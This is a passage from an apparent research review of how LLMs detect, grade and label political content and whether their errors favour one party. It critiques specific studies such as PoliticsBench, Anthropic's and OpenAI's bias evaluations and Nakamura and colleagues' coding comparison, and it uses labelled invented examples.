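These results come from a small, specially trained model. The researchers also gave LLMs written instructions and tested them on a sample of 28,000 articles, where DeepSeek Reasoner scored 0.52 and DeBERTa 0.41. DeepSeek Reasoner's reasoning often referred to the reputation of publishers and people named in an article. This may improve accuracy, but a reputation can mislead a model in the same way as a party name. The researchers didn't compare the LLMs' errors by political side, but Feng and colleagues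 tested partisan copies of RoBERTa and showed that a model's training text can affect which side's misinformation it detects.

### Fact-checking bots with left or right sources

An LLM that searches the web can reach different verdicts depending on what it finds. For *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two fact-checking bots with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One could search only left-leaning news outlets and the other only right-leaning ones, and each had instructions to express the views of its side. Both were supposed to cite fact-checking websites, such as Snopes, where possible.

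In two studies, 705 Americans used the bots to check political headlines. The headlines were balanced between true and false, and between favourable to Democrats and favourable to Republicans. The ranges below give the results of the two studies.

| | False headlines labelled correctly | True headlines labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Left bot | 90–91% | 88–91% |
| Right bot | 85–91% | 80–86% |

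GPT-5.1 produced both sets of verdicts, so a fixed leaning in the model can't by itself explain the difference. The sources each bot could use are a plausible cause, especially for the true headlines. All the false headlines came from fact-checking sites, which both bots could use, but only 38% of the true headlines came from such sites. The rest came from the news agencies Reuters and the Associated Press. If the right-leaning outlets had not reported a true story, the right bot had less evidence to confirm it.

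The bots also had different political instructions, which could have had the same effect. Testing each list of sources with neutral instructions would show how much of the gap the sources explain. Reporting accuracy separately for headlines that favour each party would also help, since a bot could rate too many headlines as true when they favour one party and too many as false when they favour the other.

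In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) had a Llama model write passages supporting or refuting a claim, then used each passage to search for evidence. About half of the documents retrieved for each slant were unique to it, but the final verdicts changed little. However, both searches used the same collection of documents, whereas He and colleagues' bots had to rely largely on separate outlets.

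When a bot wrongly rejected a true headline, readers' trust in it fell by about one point on a five-point scale, roughly as much as trust rose when the bot was right.

### PolitiFact claims and the speaker's party

The American fact-checker PolitiFact rates claims on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 LLMs, since superseded, on more than 6,000 of these claims. Standard models without extra evidence had macro F1 scores of about 0.1 to 0.3. When given summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, GPT-4o scored 0.90.

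These are overall scores and don't show whether the models did better on one party's claims. A breakdown by party would also be hard to interpret when a model can search the web. GPT-4o's search version linked to the original PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers even without the summaries. In those answers, agreement with PolitiFact mostly shows that the model found the published verdict. If it finds more of the verdicts on one party's claims, its accuracy will be higher for that party regardless of any political bias in the model.

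The search models cited mostly left-leaning sources with high reliability ratings. The analysis assigned each source a leaning based on which party's supporters shared it more on Twitter. PolitiFact counts as left-leaning because Democrats shared it more, which is weak evidence about whether its verdicts favour them.

Researchers can test the influence of party more directly by adding the speaker's party to a claim whose truth is known. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) did this with GPT-4 and Gemini, using true and false statements by Democrats and Republicans. Naming the speaker raised accuracy slightly, but naming the party did not clearly raise it. As with stance detection, opposite changes for the two parties could leave overall accuracy about the same.

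*From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) cites an observational study by Renault and colleagues in which AI assistants rated social media posts by Republicans as less accurate than posts by Democrats. The study does not establish the cause of this difference, because the two parties' supporters write different posts, which may themselves have differed in accuracy.

AlDahoul and Zaki used a better-controlled design to test another attribute, the poster's job. They showed seven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, the same 800 PolitiFact claims from posters who differed only in their job. None of the models doubted people with lower-status jobs more. The models did doubt posters more if two of their earlier posts had been rated false, which shows that the profiles affected their judgments. The same design could show whether a model doubts a claim more when a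 Republican posts it.

People's errors in such tasks can also favour one party. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) found that crowd workers' errors in judging truthfulness favoured statements from the Australian Labor Party over those from the centre-right Liberal Party. Their ratings of Republican and Democratic statements were similar on average. The workers' own political affiliation had no detectable effect, so partisan loyalty probably does not explain the Australian difference.

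### Whether honest and harmless models must lean left

The philosopher Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that models trained to be harmless and honest "must necessarily exhibit left-wing political bias". The argument has three main steps:

1. Training for harmlessness teaches a model to avoid hate speech, discrimination and exclusion. These aims match values that the left emphasises, while developers' guidelines omit values more important to conservatives, such as loyalty, authority and sanctity.
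2. Training for honesty teaches a model to follow the best evidence. Some false beliefs, such as denial of climate change, are more common on the far right, so correcting them looks like a left-wing bias.
3. A left lean is therefore a predictable result of successful training, and attempts to remove it would make models less honest or more harmful.

A difference in how often a model rejects each side's claims is not enough to show bias, because one side's claims may be false more often. Suppose that 20 of 100 claims from one side are false and 40 of 100 from the other, and that a model flags 90% of false claims and 10% of true ones. It will flag 26 claims from the first side and 42 from the second, although its error rates are the same for both. To test for bias, researchers have to compare the model's error rates on claims from each side that are equally true.

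It is hard to know how common false claims are on each side, because fact-checkers don't choose claims at random. Verhoeven and colleagues point out that fact-checkers tend to select popular, verifiable claims, which leaves out much opinion and speculation. If they check one party's doubtful claims more often, that party will appear less truthful in their archive than it is. A model that learns from the archive could then become too suspicious of that party's true claims.

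Many political statements also express values, which evidence alone cannot settle. Nobody can check whether family leave *should* be compulsory, so training for truth gives no reason to score either statement in that pair higher. Hagendorff cites Fulay and colleagues as evidence that truth training increases left-wing bias, and suggests that the likely reason is scientific consensus on subjects such as climate and public health. Fulay and colleagues' results by topic don't fit this explanation well, since the truth-trained models scored right-leaning statements slightly higher on healthcare and favoured left-leaning statements much more on labor unions than on climate.

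For questions of value, the argument depends on harmlessness, but people disagree about what counts as harm. An opponent of abortion may consider it the taking of a human life, while a supporter of abortion rights sees harm in denying women the choice. An instruction to avoid harm doesn't settle this disagreement. Hagendorff argues more convincingly that guidelines which name fairness but not loyalty or authority will tend to favour one side. This is a reason to expect a left lean from those particular guidelines, but not from every attempt to make a model harmless.

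The evidence on where the lean comes from is also mixed. Hagendorff writes that it appears to enter after a model's initial training on large amounts of text. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found that models with only this initial training gave mostly left-leaning policy recommendations, though the lean was generally milder than in chat models. GPT-4o mini judged the recommendations, so its errors could affect this result. Earlier research cited by Fulay and colleagues found that models were further to the right after initial training and moved left with later training.

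Whether later training introduces a bias can depend on the method used. AlDahoul and Zaki compared two chat models built from the same version of Llama. The one trained with the open Tülu-3 method became more doubtful of claims by people with lower-status jobs, by less than one percentage point, while Meta's own version did not. This result concerns jobs rather than politics.

Hagendorff's argument is about the views models express. Even if it is correct, it does not justify wrongly flagging reliable right-leaning publishers more often than reliable left-leaning ones, because those errors make a model less truthful.

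## Models that grade the political answers of other models

Many tests of political bias use two models. One answers political questions, and the other, the grader, scores the answers for slant. Ideology here means the leaning of the answer. If the grader misjudges answers from one side, its mistakes become part of the other model's result:

reported slant = actual slant + grader's error

A grader's scores usually appear in a published comparison, unlike a reward model's scores. If the grader makes the same error on every answer, the ranking of the models is still correct, but a claim that they lean left or right may be wrong.

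### Three graders and three control answers

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) had eight models role-play 20 scenarios, such as a city installing AI cameras to stop muggings. Each scenario has four stages that put growing pressure on the model to take a side. Afterwards the model steps out of its role and reflects on what it said.

Three graders gave each answer between 0 and 20 points for each of ten traits. Five traits count as left-wing: progress, egalitarianism, openness to difference, collective responsibility and nuanced pragmatism. The other five count as right-wing: tradition, deference to authority, risk aversion, individual responsibility and moral certainty. The overall score runs from −100 (right) to +100 (left):

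overall score = sum over the ten traits of weight × (points − 10)

The weights sum to zero. They are positive for left-wing traits and negative for right-wing ones, with absolute values between 0.875 and 1.125.

Khetan and Khetan chose graders with different leanings in their early tests. Grok-4.1 was furthest right, GPT-4.1-mini was furthest left, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was near the middle. The graders agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 to 0.91. They also scored three control answers whose leaning was known:

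| Control answer | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly left | +50.1 | 7.8 |
| Balanced | +15.5 | 1.6 |
| Clearly right | −62.3 | 10.6 |

The graders can tell the three answers apart, but they place the balanced one 15.5 points to the left of zero. Their high kappa doesn't rule out a shared error, just as it wouldn't for human coders, because kappa compares the graders only with one another.

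Grok and GPT gave the balanced answer nearly the same score, so the offset probably comes from something they share, such as similar training text or the scoring rules, rather than from their different leanings. If so, using graders with different leanings would do little to cancel it.

### How the scoring rules can produce the offset

The rules alone could be enough. Moral certainty counts as right-wing and nuance as left-wing, whatever position the answer takes. Suppose a balanced answer gets 18 points for nuance, 2 for moral certainty and 10 for everything else:

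0.875 × (18 − 10) − 1 × (2 − 10) = 7 + 8 = +15

This is almost exactly what the balanced control answer scored, and it requires no political leaning in the graders.

Khetan and Khetan also note that the right-wing answer is further from zero than the left-wing one, and conclude that the graders penalise right-wing answers strongly. The rules could also explain the difference. Partisans on both sides tend to sound certain, which under these rules moves both scores to the right. If the two control answers would otherwise have scored +56.2 and −56.2, a shift of 6.1 points would produce the published scores. Alternatively, the right-wing answer may have been more extreme.

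Khetan and Khetan suggest reversing the scale, so that left is −100, as a future check. This is unlikely to help, because the graders award points for traits and the formula assigns those points a left or right direction afterwards. Rescoring the control answers without counting nuance and moral certainty would be more useful.

### What the offset does to a model's score

The simplest correction is to subtract 15.5 from every score, so that the balanced control scores zero. If the scoring rules cause the offset, a better correction is to leave out the two traits responsible. The next table shows the results of both corrections, calculated from the published trait scores.

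| Model | Published score | Minus 15.5 | Without nuance and moral certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +27.6 | +12.1 | +20.8 |
| Qwen-3 (2507 version) | +25.2 | +9.7 | +25.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +24.5 | +9.0 | +19.7 |
| Llama | +22.3 | +6.8 | +21.3 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | +21.6 | +6.1 | +21.0 |
| Qwen-3 | +20.0 | +4.5 | +19.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +14.2 | −1.3 | +14.7 |
| Grok-4.1 | −17.8 | −33.3 | −10.1 |

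The two corrections give different results. Subtracting 15.5 puts Gemini slightly right of centre and Grok far to the right. Leaving out the two traits barely changes most models' scores, because the graders rated their answers as both nuanced and morally certain, and the two effects cancel out. It changes the scores of Claude and Grok the most, reducing the gap between them from 45 points to 31. About a third of that gap therefore comes from Claude's answers sounding nuanced and Grok's sounding morally certain.

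The right correction depends on why the balanced answer scored +15.5, which its scores for the individual traits would show. If the rules are the cause, seven of the eight models still lean left. If the graders lean by the same amount on every answer, most of the models are much closer to the centre than their published scores indicate.

The paper also contains another set of overall scores, which differ from these by up to 16 points, with Llama at +38.6 and Grok at −7.8. In that set, whether Grok counts as neutral or right-wing depends on which score is treated as neutral. Grok's score does not differ significantly from zero, but it is 23 points to the right of +15.5, more than three times the standard error of 6.9.

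The score would not measure policy positions even if its zero point were well placed, because the traits describe values and ways of reasoning. A model can reason in a "left-wing" style towards a conservative conclusion. In the summary of five topics, Claude opposed a $25 minimum wage, a halfway house in the neighbourhood and teaching gender theory in elementary schools, yet its overall score is clearly left-wing.

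### Comparing graders with people

Khetan and Khetan compared their graders with one another and with the control answers. Two other studies from 2026 had people rate a sample of the answers that the graders rated, with different results.

| | Fu and colleagues | Macmillan-Scott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between graders and people | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Answers checked | 100 | 200 |
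| How they were chosen | From the condition where graders agreed least | Evenly across topics, regardless of agreement |
| Human raters | Three lab volunteers outside the project | Three members of the research team |
| What people rated | Left or right, on seven points | For or against a position, on five points |
| Correlation between individual people | Not reported | 0.77 |
| Separate results for left and right | No | No |

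In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied how much a model's answer shifts when the user reveals a political identity or opinion. The checked answers responded to both at once. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked models the same question in opposing political terms, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants", or added a slanted premise.

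The choice of answers probably explains part of the difference. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) compared a Claude grader with two people on 50 pairs of answers, half chosen at random and half chosen for disagreement. Kappa was 0.50 overall but 0.69 on the random half. Fu and colleagues deliberately chose difficult answers, so their figure of 0.63 may understate how well their graders do on ordinary ones.

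The task also matters, because raters can usually tell whether an answer supports a stated position, but placing it on a left-right scale also requires judging what each side believes. The lower correlation may partly reflect inconsistent human ratings, since Fu and colleagues don't report how well their volunteers agreed with one another.

The 0.85 may not apply to the best-known models, because all 200 answers came from open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Any two of the three graders agreed on the category (for, neutral or against) 70% to 78% of the time on answers from open-weight models, but only 40% to 58% of the time on answers from Claude, GPT and Gemini models. This may be because those models hedge more, so small differences in where graders draw the line between neutral and the other categories change many labels.

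The choice of grader affects some findings much more than others. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that opposing terms shifted the average stance by similar amounts whichever grader they used. But open-weight models were counted as switching sides in 7.8% of question pairs with one grader and 20.5% with another, because the count depends on the neutral point.

A correlation can't detect a misplaced neutral point, and it can easily miss errors that affect only one side. In this invented example, the grader rates every right-wing answer one point too far right:

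| Answer | People | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly left | −2 | −2 |
| Slightly left | −1 | −1 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly right | +1 | +2 |
| Clearly right | +2 | +3 |

The correlation is 0.99, although the grader is wrong about every right-wing answer. Reporting the average signed difference separately for left-wing and right-wing answers would reveal the problem. Both studies have the ratings needed to do this.

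Fu and colleagues try to avoid the problem by reporting only how far an answer moves from the same model's baseline. This removes any error that is equal in both conditions. But if the grader stretches one side of the scale, as in the example, a move to the right would still look larger than an equal move to the left. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their scale may be asymmetric.

People also disagree about political leaning. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, had three people label a small set of political documents left, centre or right. Any two of them gave the same label 64.0% of the time on average. GPT-4o agreed with them 62.7% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 60.0%, which Kim and colleagues considered close enough to use GPT-4o-mini as their grader.

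These numbers don't show whether GPT-4o-mini's disagreements with people are random or favour one side. The published prompts also give the grader a different task, which is to judge separately whether a text has any liberal aspect and whether it has any conservative aspect.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

AI companies now publish such evaluations of their own models, under some political pressure. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic highlighted Claude's neutrality as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI".

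Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in a pair make the same kind of request from opposing sides, such as a persuasive essay for each party's healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three criteria:

- even-handedness: whether both answers are equally detailed, helpful and well supported
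- opposing perspectives: whether an answer acknowledges the other side
- refusals: whether the model declines the request

Because the grader compares two answers with each other, it doesn't have to decide where the political centre is. The results for even-handedness were:

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
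| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

These scores don't show which side a model favours. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated about 81 of the 1,350 pairs unequally, the left might have received the better answer in all 81, or in only half of them. The test would show a leaning only if the grader recorded which answer in each pair was better.

Claude ran with its usual system prompt (standing instructions from the developer, including one to be even-handed), while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that such prompts can noticeably affect the results.

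To check the grader, Anthropic repeated part of the grading with other models. On even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94% of pairs and with GPT-5 on 92%. In a similar evaluation, human graders agreed with one another on 85%. Anthropic describes the models as more consistent than people, and these figures support that, but it does not report how often the models agreed with people.

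The 92% agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because most pairs are rated even-handed and graders would often agree by chance. The six scores in the table average 89.5%, and two graders that each rated that share of pairs even-handed at random would agree on 81% of them. Correcting for chance agreement gives a kappa of about 0.57, assuming that GPT-5 rated a similar share even-handed and that the sample covered the models equally.

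The even-handedness scores that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the six models had a correlation of 0.86. Because there were only six models and one scored far below the rest, this correlation is weak evidence about whether the two graders would rank the top four the same way.

The graders differed most on Llama 4. According to Anthropic, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one answer politely avoided the request or one side's case was clearly more persuasive. Claude rated such pairs as uneven. Both graders had the same instructions, so the ratings depend partly on how the grader interprets "even-handed".

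Anthropic corrected the reported share of Sonnet 4.5's answers that acknowledge opposing views from 28% to 35% eleven days after publication. It has since included a section on political even-handedness in a safety report on a newer model. Anthropic published the prompts and grading instructions in its *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, so other researchers can repeat the test with a different grader model or with human graders.

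### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI uses about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions: one neutral, one mildly liberal, one mildly conservative, and an emotionally charged one from each side. In one charged conservative question, the user says that the country is being invaded and asks why the military isn't securing the border.

The grader, GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). It looks for five faults:

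- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without good reason

OpenAI validated the grader with reference answers written to illustrate its standard of objectivity. These answers did not score zero, so a low score above zero doesn't necessarily indicate bias. The score of a good answer is a more useful baseline than zero, as with the balanced control answer in *PoliticsBench*. OpenAI gives no figure for how closely the grader agrees with people.

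The company reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. GPT-5 thinking was both the grader and one of the models that improved, so it may have preferred answers in its own style. Having people or another company's model grade the same answers would test this.

OpenAI also found that charged liberal questions reduced the objectivity of models' answers more than charged conservative ones. The models may be more inclined to agree with liberal users, the liberal questions may be more provocative, or the grader may detect liberal slant more readily. Comparing the reference answers' scores for the two kinds of question would help distinguish these explanations, because those answers are meant to be equally objective.

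### Outside criticism and a better baseline

Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, objects that OpenAI never defines bias and instead measures five behaviours, such as expressing opinions or echoing a user's emotional language. Together these behaviours amount to a working definition. But most of them concern how the model treats the user, and a model could avoid those while still describing one party less fairly than the other.

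Abboud and colleagues argue that both companies' tests often miss subtle differences in language, argument and the standards applied. This criticism is only partly fair to Anthropic's test, in which the grader compares the depth and evidence of two answers. Abboud and colleagues' own test better separates bias from ordinary variation, but it concerns countries rather than the political left and right.

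In one study, seven models answered pairs of prompts about the same invented military incident, with the aggressor and the victim swapped. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the difference between the two answers from 0 to 15. Some pairs involved countries in conflict or tension, such as Russia and Ukraine. Others involved fictional countries or countries without a recent conflict, and these provide a baseline because models have little reason to favour one side.

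The baseline changes the results considerably. Without it, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-122B look similarly biased, with scores of 4.53 and 4.96 on the countries in conflict or tension. But GPT-OSS-20B also scored 3.75 on the baseline pairs, a difference of only 0.78, compared with 2.11 for Qwen.

Abboud and colleagues also tried a second grader, GLM-4.7. It ranked the models almost identically but scored them 1.5 to 2.2 points higher, which again shows that graders can agree on a ranking but not on the scores. When the country names were hidden from the graders, the scores Claude gave hardly changed, so its opinions of the countries probably don't explain the results. Hiding party names would show whether a grader reacts to them.

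## Fourteen political science studies recoded by humans and models

A model may agree less with human labels on one party's texts because those texts are harder for anyone to label. Nakamura and colleagues found that most of the LLMs they tested agree with human coders about as well as the coders agree with one another, and that people and models tend to disagree about the same texts. They did not sort the texts by ideology, so their results can't show whether one side's texts are harder to label. But the results do suggest comparing any gap in a model's agreement with human coders to the gap in the coders' agreement with one another on the same texts.

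### The texts, coders and models

Thirteen of the 14 studies appeared in three leading political science journals between 2018 and 2025. The researchers added the fourteenth, on climate change and security, as a hard case because the concept is probably rare in the models' training text. They took one yes-or-no question and 100 random texts from each study.

The three authors, all doctoral students at Harvard with training in political science, each labelled every text separately and did not discuss difficult cases, since that would have given them information the models lacked. Thirteen models, from Mistral 7B (2024) to GPT-5.5 (2026), labelled the same texts with the same codebooks. 165 American crowd workers also each labelled 20 texts from one study, 10 on which the models agreed most and 10 on which they agreed least.

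Most of the original codebooks are unpublished, so the researchers wrote new ones based on the published articles, using drafts by GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was also one of the models tested, and a codebook drafted by an LLM may be unusually easy for LLMs to follow. The researchers therefore repeated the test with existing detailed codebooks from three other projects and got similar results. One task was to label sentences from British manifestos as economic policy, social policy or neither. The six original coders had an average alpha of 0.45 with one another, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had about 0.44 with those coders.

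### How well people and models agreed

Agreement among the three coders varied greatly. These are six of the 14 tasks:

| Question | Krippendorff's alpha | Average agreement between two coders |
|---|---|---|
| Does a campaign message attack the opponent? | 0.87 | 99% |
| Does a World Bank loan condition concern fiscal policy? | 0.73 | 88% |
| Does a speech treat climate change as a security issue? | 0.43 | 87% |
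| Does a text concern gun regulation? | 0.41 | 72% |
| Does a memo focus on an adversary's politics? | 0.27 | 64% |
| Does a parliamentary speech use emotive language? | −0.02 | 53% |

The coders agreed about emotive language no more often than expected by chance. In one of the disputed speeches, a minister thanks a colleague for running an effective campaign, and it is unclear from the codebook whether such courtesies count as emotive.

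Models also agreed less with the coders on tasks where the coders agreed less with each other. The next table gives average alphas for the seven studies where the coders agreed more with each other and the seven where they agreed less.

| | Coders agreed more | Coders agreed less |
|---|---|---|
| Coders with one another | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Models with coders (all models except Mistral 7B) | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

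The models' apparent advantage over the humans in the right-hand column is partly a result of how the researchers grouped the studies. They sorted the studies by the human coders' own alpha, which varies by chance when there are only 100 texts, so studies in which the coders happened to agree poorly ended up on the right. Across all 14 studies, the coders' average alpha is 0.45, and the averages for the 12 models are between 0.38 and 0.54.

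The coders also had no practice round or joint training. A trained team would probably agree more, so the human baseline is likely too low.

Crowd workers agreed with the coders less than the models did. On the texts that all three groups labelled, the average alpha with the coders was 0.20 for crowd workers and 0.33 for models. A researcher who uses crowd labels as the standard may therefore attribute disagreement to a model when it comes from the crowd workers.

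In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' study of slanted questions, the model graders also agreed with one another about as closely as the human raters did, with a correlation of 0.79. But the graders' median and the human consensus fell on the same side of neutral for only 80.5% of the answers.

### Disagreement on the same texts

The three coders disagreed on 395 of the 1,400 texts. To find out whether these texts were also harder for the models, Nakamura and colleagues set aside one coder's labels at a time. They called a text clear if the other two coders agreed and ambiguous if they did not, then measured how often the models' labels matched the ones set aside.

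| | Clear texts | Ambiguous texts |
|---|---|---|
| Studies where coders agreed more | 89% | 66% |
| Studies where coders agreed less | 81% | 65% |

With three coders and two possible labels, the coder set aside is always in the majority on an ambiguous text. The right-hand column therefore shows that the models chose the majority's label about two thirds of the time, compared with half the time for random guessing.

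The models also disagreed more with one another on texts that divided the coders. The researchers measured this with Gini impurity:

Gini impurity = 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of models that answer yes. The score is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. If 11 of the 13 models answer yes, it is 0.26. The average score was about 0.08 on texts where the coders were unanimous and about 0.25 on the others.

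Expertise did not remove the difficulty. Five specialists with doctorates labelled texts from two of the studies, 20 texts from each:

| Agreement | Texts on which models agreed most | Texts on which models agreed least |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists with one another | 93% | 60% |
| The three coders with one another | 93% | 60% |
| Models with specialists | 90% | 56% |

The exact figures are uncertain because there are so few texts, but the drop among specialists is large. This is good evidence that much of the disagreement comes from the texts and codebooks rather than the models.

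It is hard to predict which texts will cause disagreement. The researchers tested six features, including rare words, negation and hedging words such as "perhaps". The only significant result was that human coders disagreed more about longer texts. A text's ambiguity seems to depend mostly on how it fits the codebook's categories. A researcher therefore can't assume that a party's speeches are harder to label because they use more complicated language, and has to measure how much people disagree about them.

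### What a clearer codebook changed

For the question about adversaries' politics, coders had to decide whether each text advising American leaders during Cold War crises focused on an opponent's politics or on military matters. One of the researchers wrote a more detailed codebook for this question, with clearer definitions, guidance on mixed cases and examples.

With the new codebook, alpha among the three coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Agreement with the coders also rose for most of the recent models, and several reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse, possibly because the longer instructions were harder for them to apply.

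The same three people labelled the same texts twice, so memory or practice may have contributed to their improvement. The crowd experiment avoids this problem because each worker received a randomly assigned codebook. The clearer codebook lowered Gini impurity among the workers from 0.42 to 0.29. Their agreement with the coders rose from 60% to 66%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

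In a separate test, the researchers gave seven models 64 versions of each prompt, with different parts left out. Explicit classification rules raised agreement with the coders by about three percentage points, more than any other part. An instruction to reason step by step added less than one point.

A vague codebook could also make coders agree less about one party's texts than another's. For example, the rules for labelling hostility to migrants might not mention legalistic demands for border control. If one party makes many such demands, both people and models will disagree more about how to label its speeches. Adding a rule for these cases should then narrow the gap for both. If it narrows only for the humans, something in the model is probably contributing to the gap.

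### Comparing the model's gap with the human gap

To use human disagreement as a baseline, researchers need at least two human labels for every text, and have to calculate agreement separately for each ideology. In this invented example, two models label texts from two parties:

| Invented example | Party A | Party B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human coders agree | 88% | 74% | 14 points |
| Model 1 agrees with a human coder | 85% | 71% | 14 points |
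| Model 2 agrees with a human coder | 85% | 61% | 24 points |

excess gap = model-human gap − human-human gap

Model 1 has an excess gap of zero because its agreement with people drops on Party B's texts only as much as people's agreement with one another does. Model 2 has an excess gap of 10 points, which isn't explained by how hard the texts are for people. The cause could be a political leaning or a weakness that people don't share, such as misreading quotations, as in the Bundestag speeches.

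As with the TikTok labels, the comparison should use individual coders rather than their majority vote. In Nakamura and colleagues' data, using the majority vote raised the models' alpha by 0.08 on average.

### Normal agreement with one-sided errors

A model can have an excess gap of zero and still favour one party. Suppose each party has 70 clear texts, which everyone labels correctly, and 30 ambiguous ones. Each human coder labels an ambiguous text as hostile half the time, independently of the other coders. The model labels all of Party A's ambiguous texts as supportive and all of Party B's as hostile.

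| Invented example | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Two human coders agree | 85% | 85% |
| Model agrees with a human coder | 85% | 85% |
| Ambiguous texts that a human labels hostile, on average | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Ambiguous texts that the model labels hostile | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| **Signed error for "hostile"** | **−15 points** | **+15 points** |

Two human coders agree with each other on half of the ambiguous texts, and the model agrees with a human coder equally often. Judged by agreement rate alone, the model is indistinguishable from another human coder, but its labels show Party B as 30 points more hostile than Party A, while the human labels show no difference.

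This is the main reason Nakamura and colleagues' results can't show that LLMs are free of political bias. A party's reputation can influence the label most when a text is ambiguous, so the texts that coders disagree on are the best ones for calculating each party's signed error or testing whether changing the party's name changes the label.

### Bounds for ambiguous texts

Nakamura and colleagues propose that researchers stop forcing every ambiguous text into one category. Their "ambiguity-aware bounds" give the lowest and highest result that any defensible set of labels could produce. For the share of hostile texts, the calculation is:

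lowest share = clearly hostile texts ÷ all texts

highest share = (clearly hostile texts + ambiguous texts) ÷ all texts

| Invented example | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly hostile texts | 10 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| Ambiguous texts | 10 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Lowest hostile share | 10% | 25% |
| Highest hostile share | 20% | 45% |

Party B is more hostile than Party A however the ambiguous texts are coded, by at least 25 − 20 = 5 percentage points and at most 45 − 10 = 35. If Party A had 20 ambiguous texts instead of 10, its share of hostile texts could be as high as 30%, and either party could be the more hostile one.

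The two extremes include the case where a model decides every ambiguous text in favour of one party and against the other. If the difference keeps the same direction even in that case, bias on the ambiguous texts alone could not have created it.

For large collections, researchers judge ambiguity by hand in a random sample of texts and estimate it in the rest from disagreement among several models. They then use the sample to correct the estimate, much as DSL corrects labels. But DSL assumes that each text has one correct label.

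Nakamura and colleagues applied the bounds to Arias's 2022 study of United Nations speeches. Arias had found that the permanent members of the Security Council were more likely than other countries to describe climate change as a security issue, and small island states less likely. Nakamura and colleagues read 200 of the 4,525 passages and judged 24 ambiguous. For example, it was unclear whether a speaker who calls climate change "a grave threat to humankind's survival" without mentioning the Security Council is describing it as a security issue.

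A majority vote of seven models gave precise-looking estimates, as did DSL. The bounds were much wider, and choosing different defensible labels for the ambiguous passages could reverse the direction of an estimated effect. Ambiguity in about one passage in eight can therefore matter more than the statistical uncertainty that researchers usually report. Arias's conclusion could still be right, because the bounds allow for extreme combinations of labels that may be unlikely.

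The method depends on people recognising ambiguity. If all the coders share a political outlook, they may consider a text clear when someone with other views would disagree, and the bounds will be too narrow. The bounds are also valid only if the labels of clear texts are correct, unless researchers correct those labels as well.

### Limits of the coders and tasks

The study doesn't compare results by ideology, which is its largest gap for anyone interested in political bias. Six experts have already labelled 5,444 of the British manifesto sentences, which come from the Conservatives, Labour and the Liberal Democrats. Researchers could calculate how much the experts disagree about each party's sentences, then add model labels and check whether the models differ from the experts more than the experts differ from each other.

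A second weakness is that the researchers did the human coding themselves. They knew the purpose of the study, and as three doctoral students at one university, they may have read texts in similar ways. They compared their labels with the original human labels from three of the fourteen studies and, on average, disagreed with those labels no more than they disagreed with one another.

For gun regulation, one of the more partisan subjects, the models and the crowd workers both agreed with the three coders less than expected by chance on the 20 texts that the crowd workers labelled. Alpha was −0.16 for the models and −0.15 for the crowd workers. The coders may have applied the rule in their own way, or the sample may be too unusual to interpret because the 20 texts were selected for extreme agreement and disagreement.

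People and models can also share a bias, as in their reactions to the far-right party's name in the Austrian experiment. Measured against a human baseline, such a shared reaction would count as normal.

### Whether annotators' backgrounds matter

If people from different groups label texts differently, a model could agree with some groups more than others. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) tested this on four collections of texts in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*. Annotators had rated toxicity in two collections, offensiveness in another and politeness in the fourth. The data included the annotators' gender and education, as well as their race in three of the collections.

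GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash each labelled the texts with three prompts. The researchers compared each model label with the labels of individual annotators, then used a regression to find what predicted agreement.

Disagreement among annotators was by far the strongest predictor. This is partly because a model can agree with only half of the annotators when they split evenly over a yes-or-no label. The choice of model mattered less, and the choice of prompt even less.

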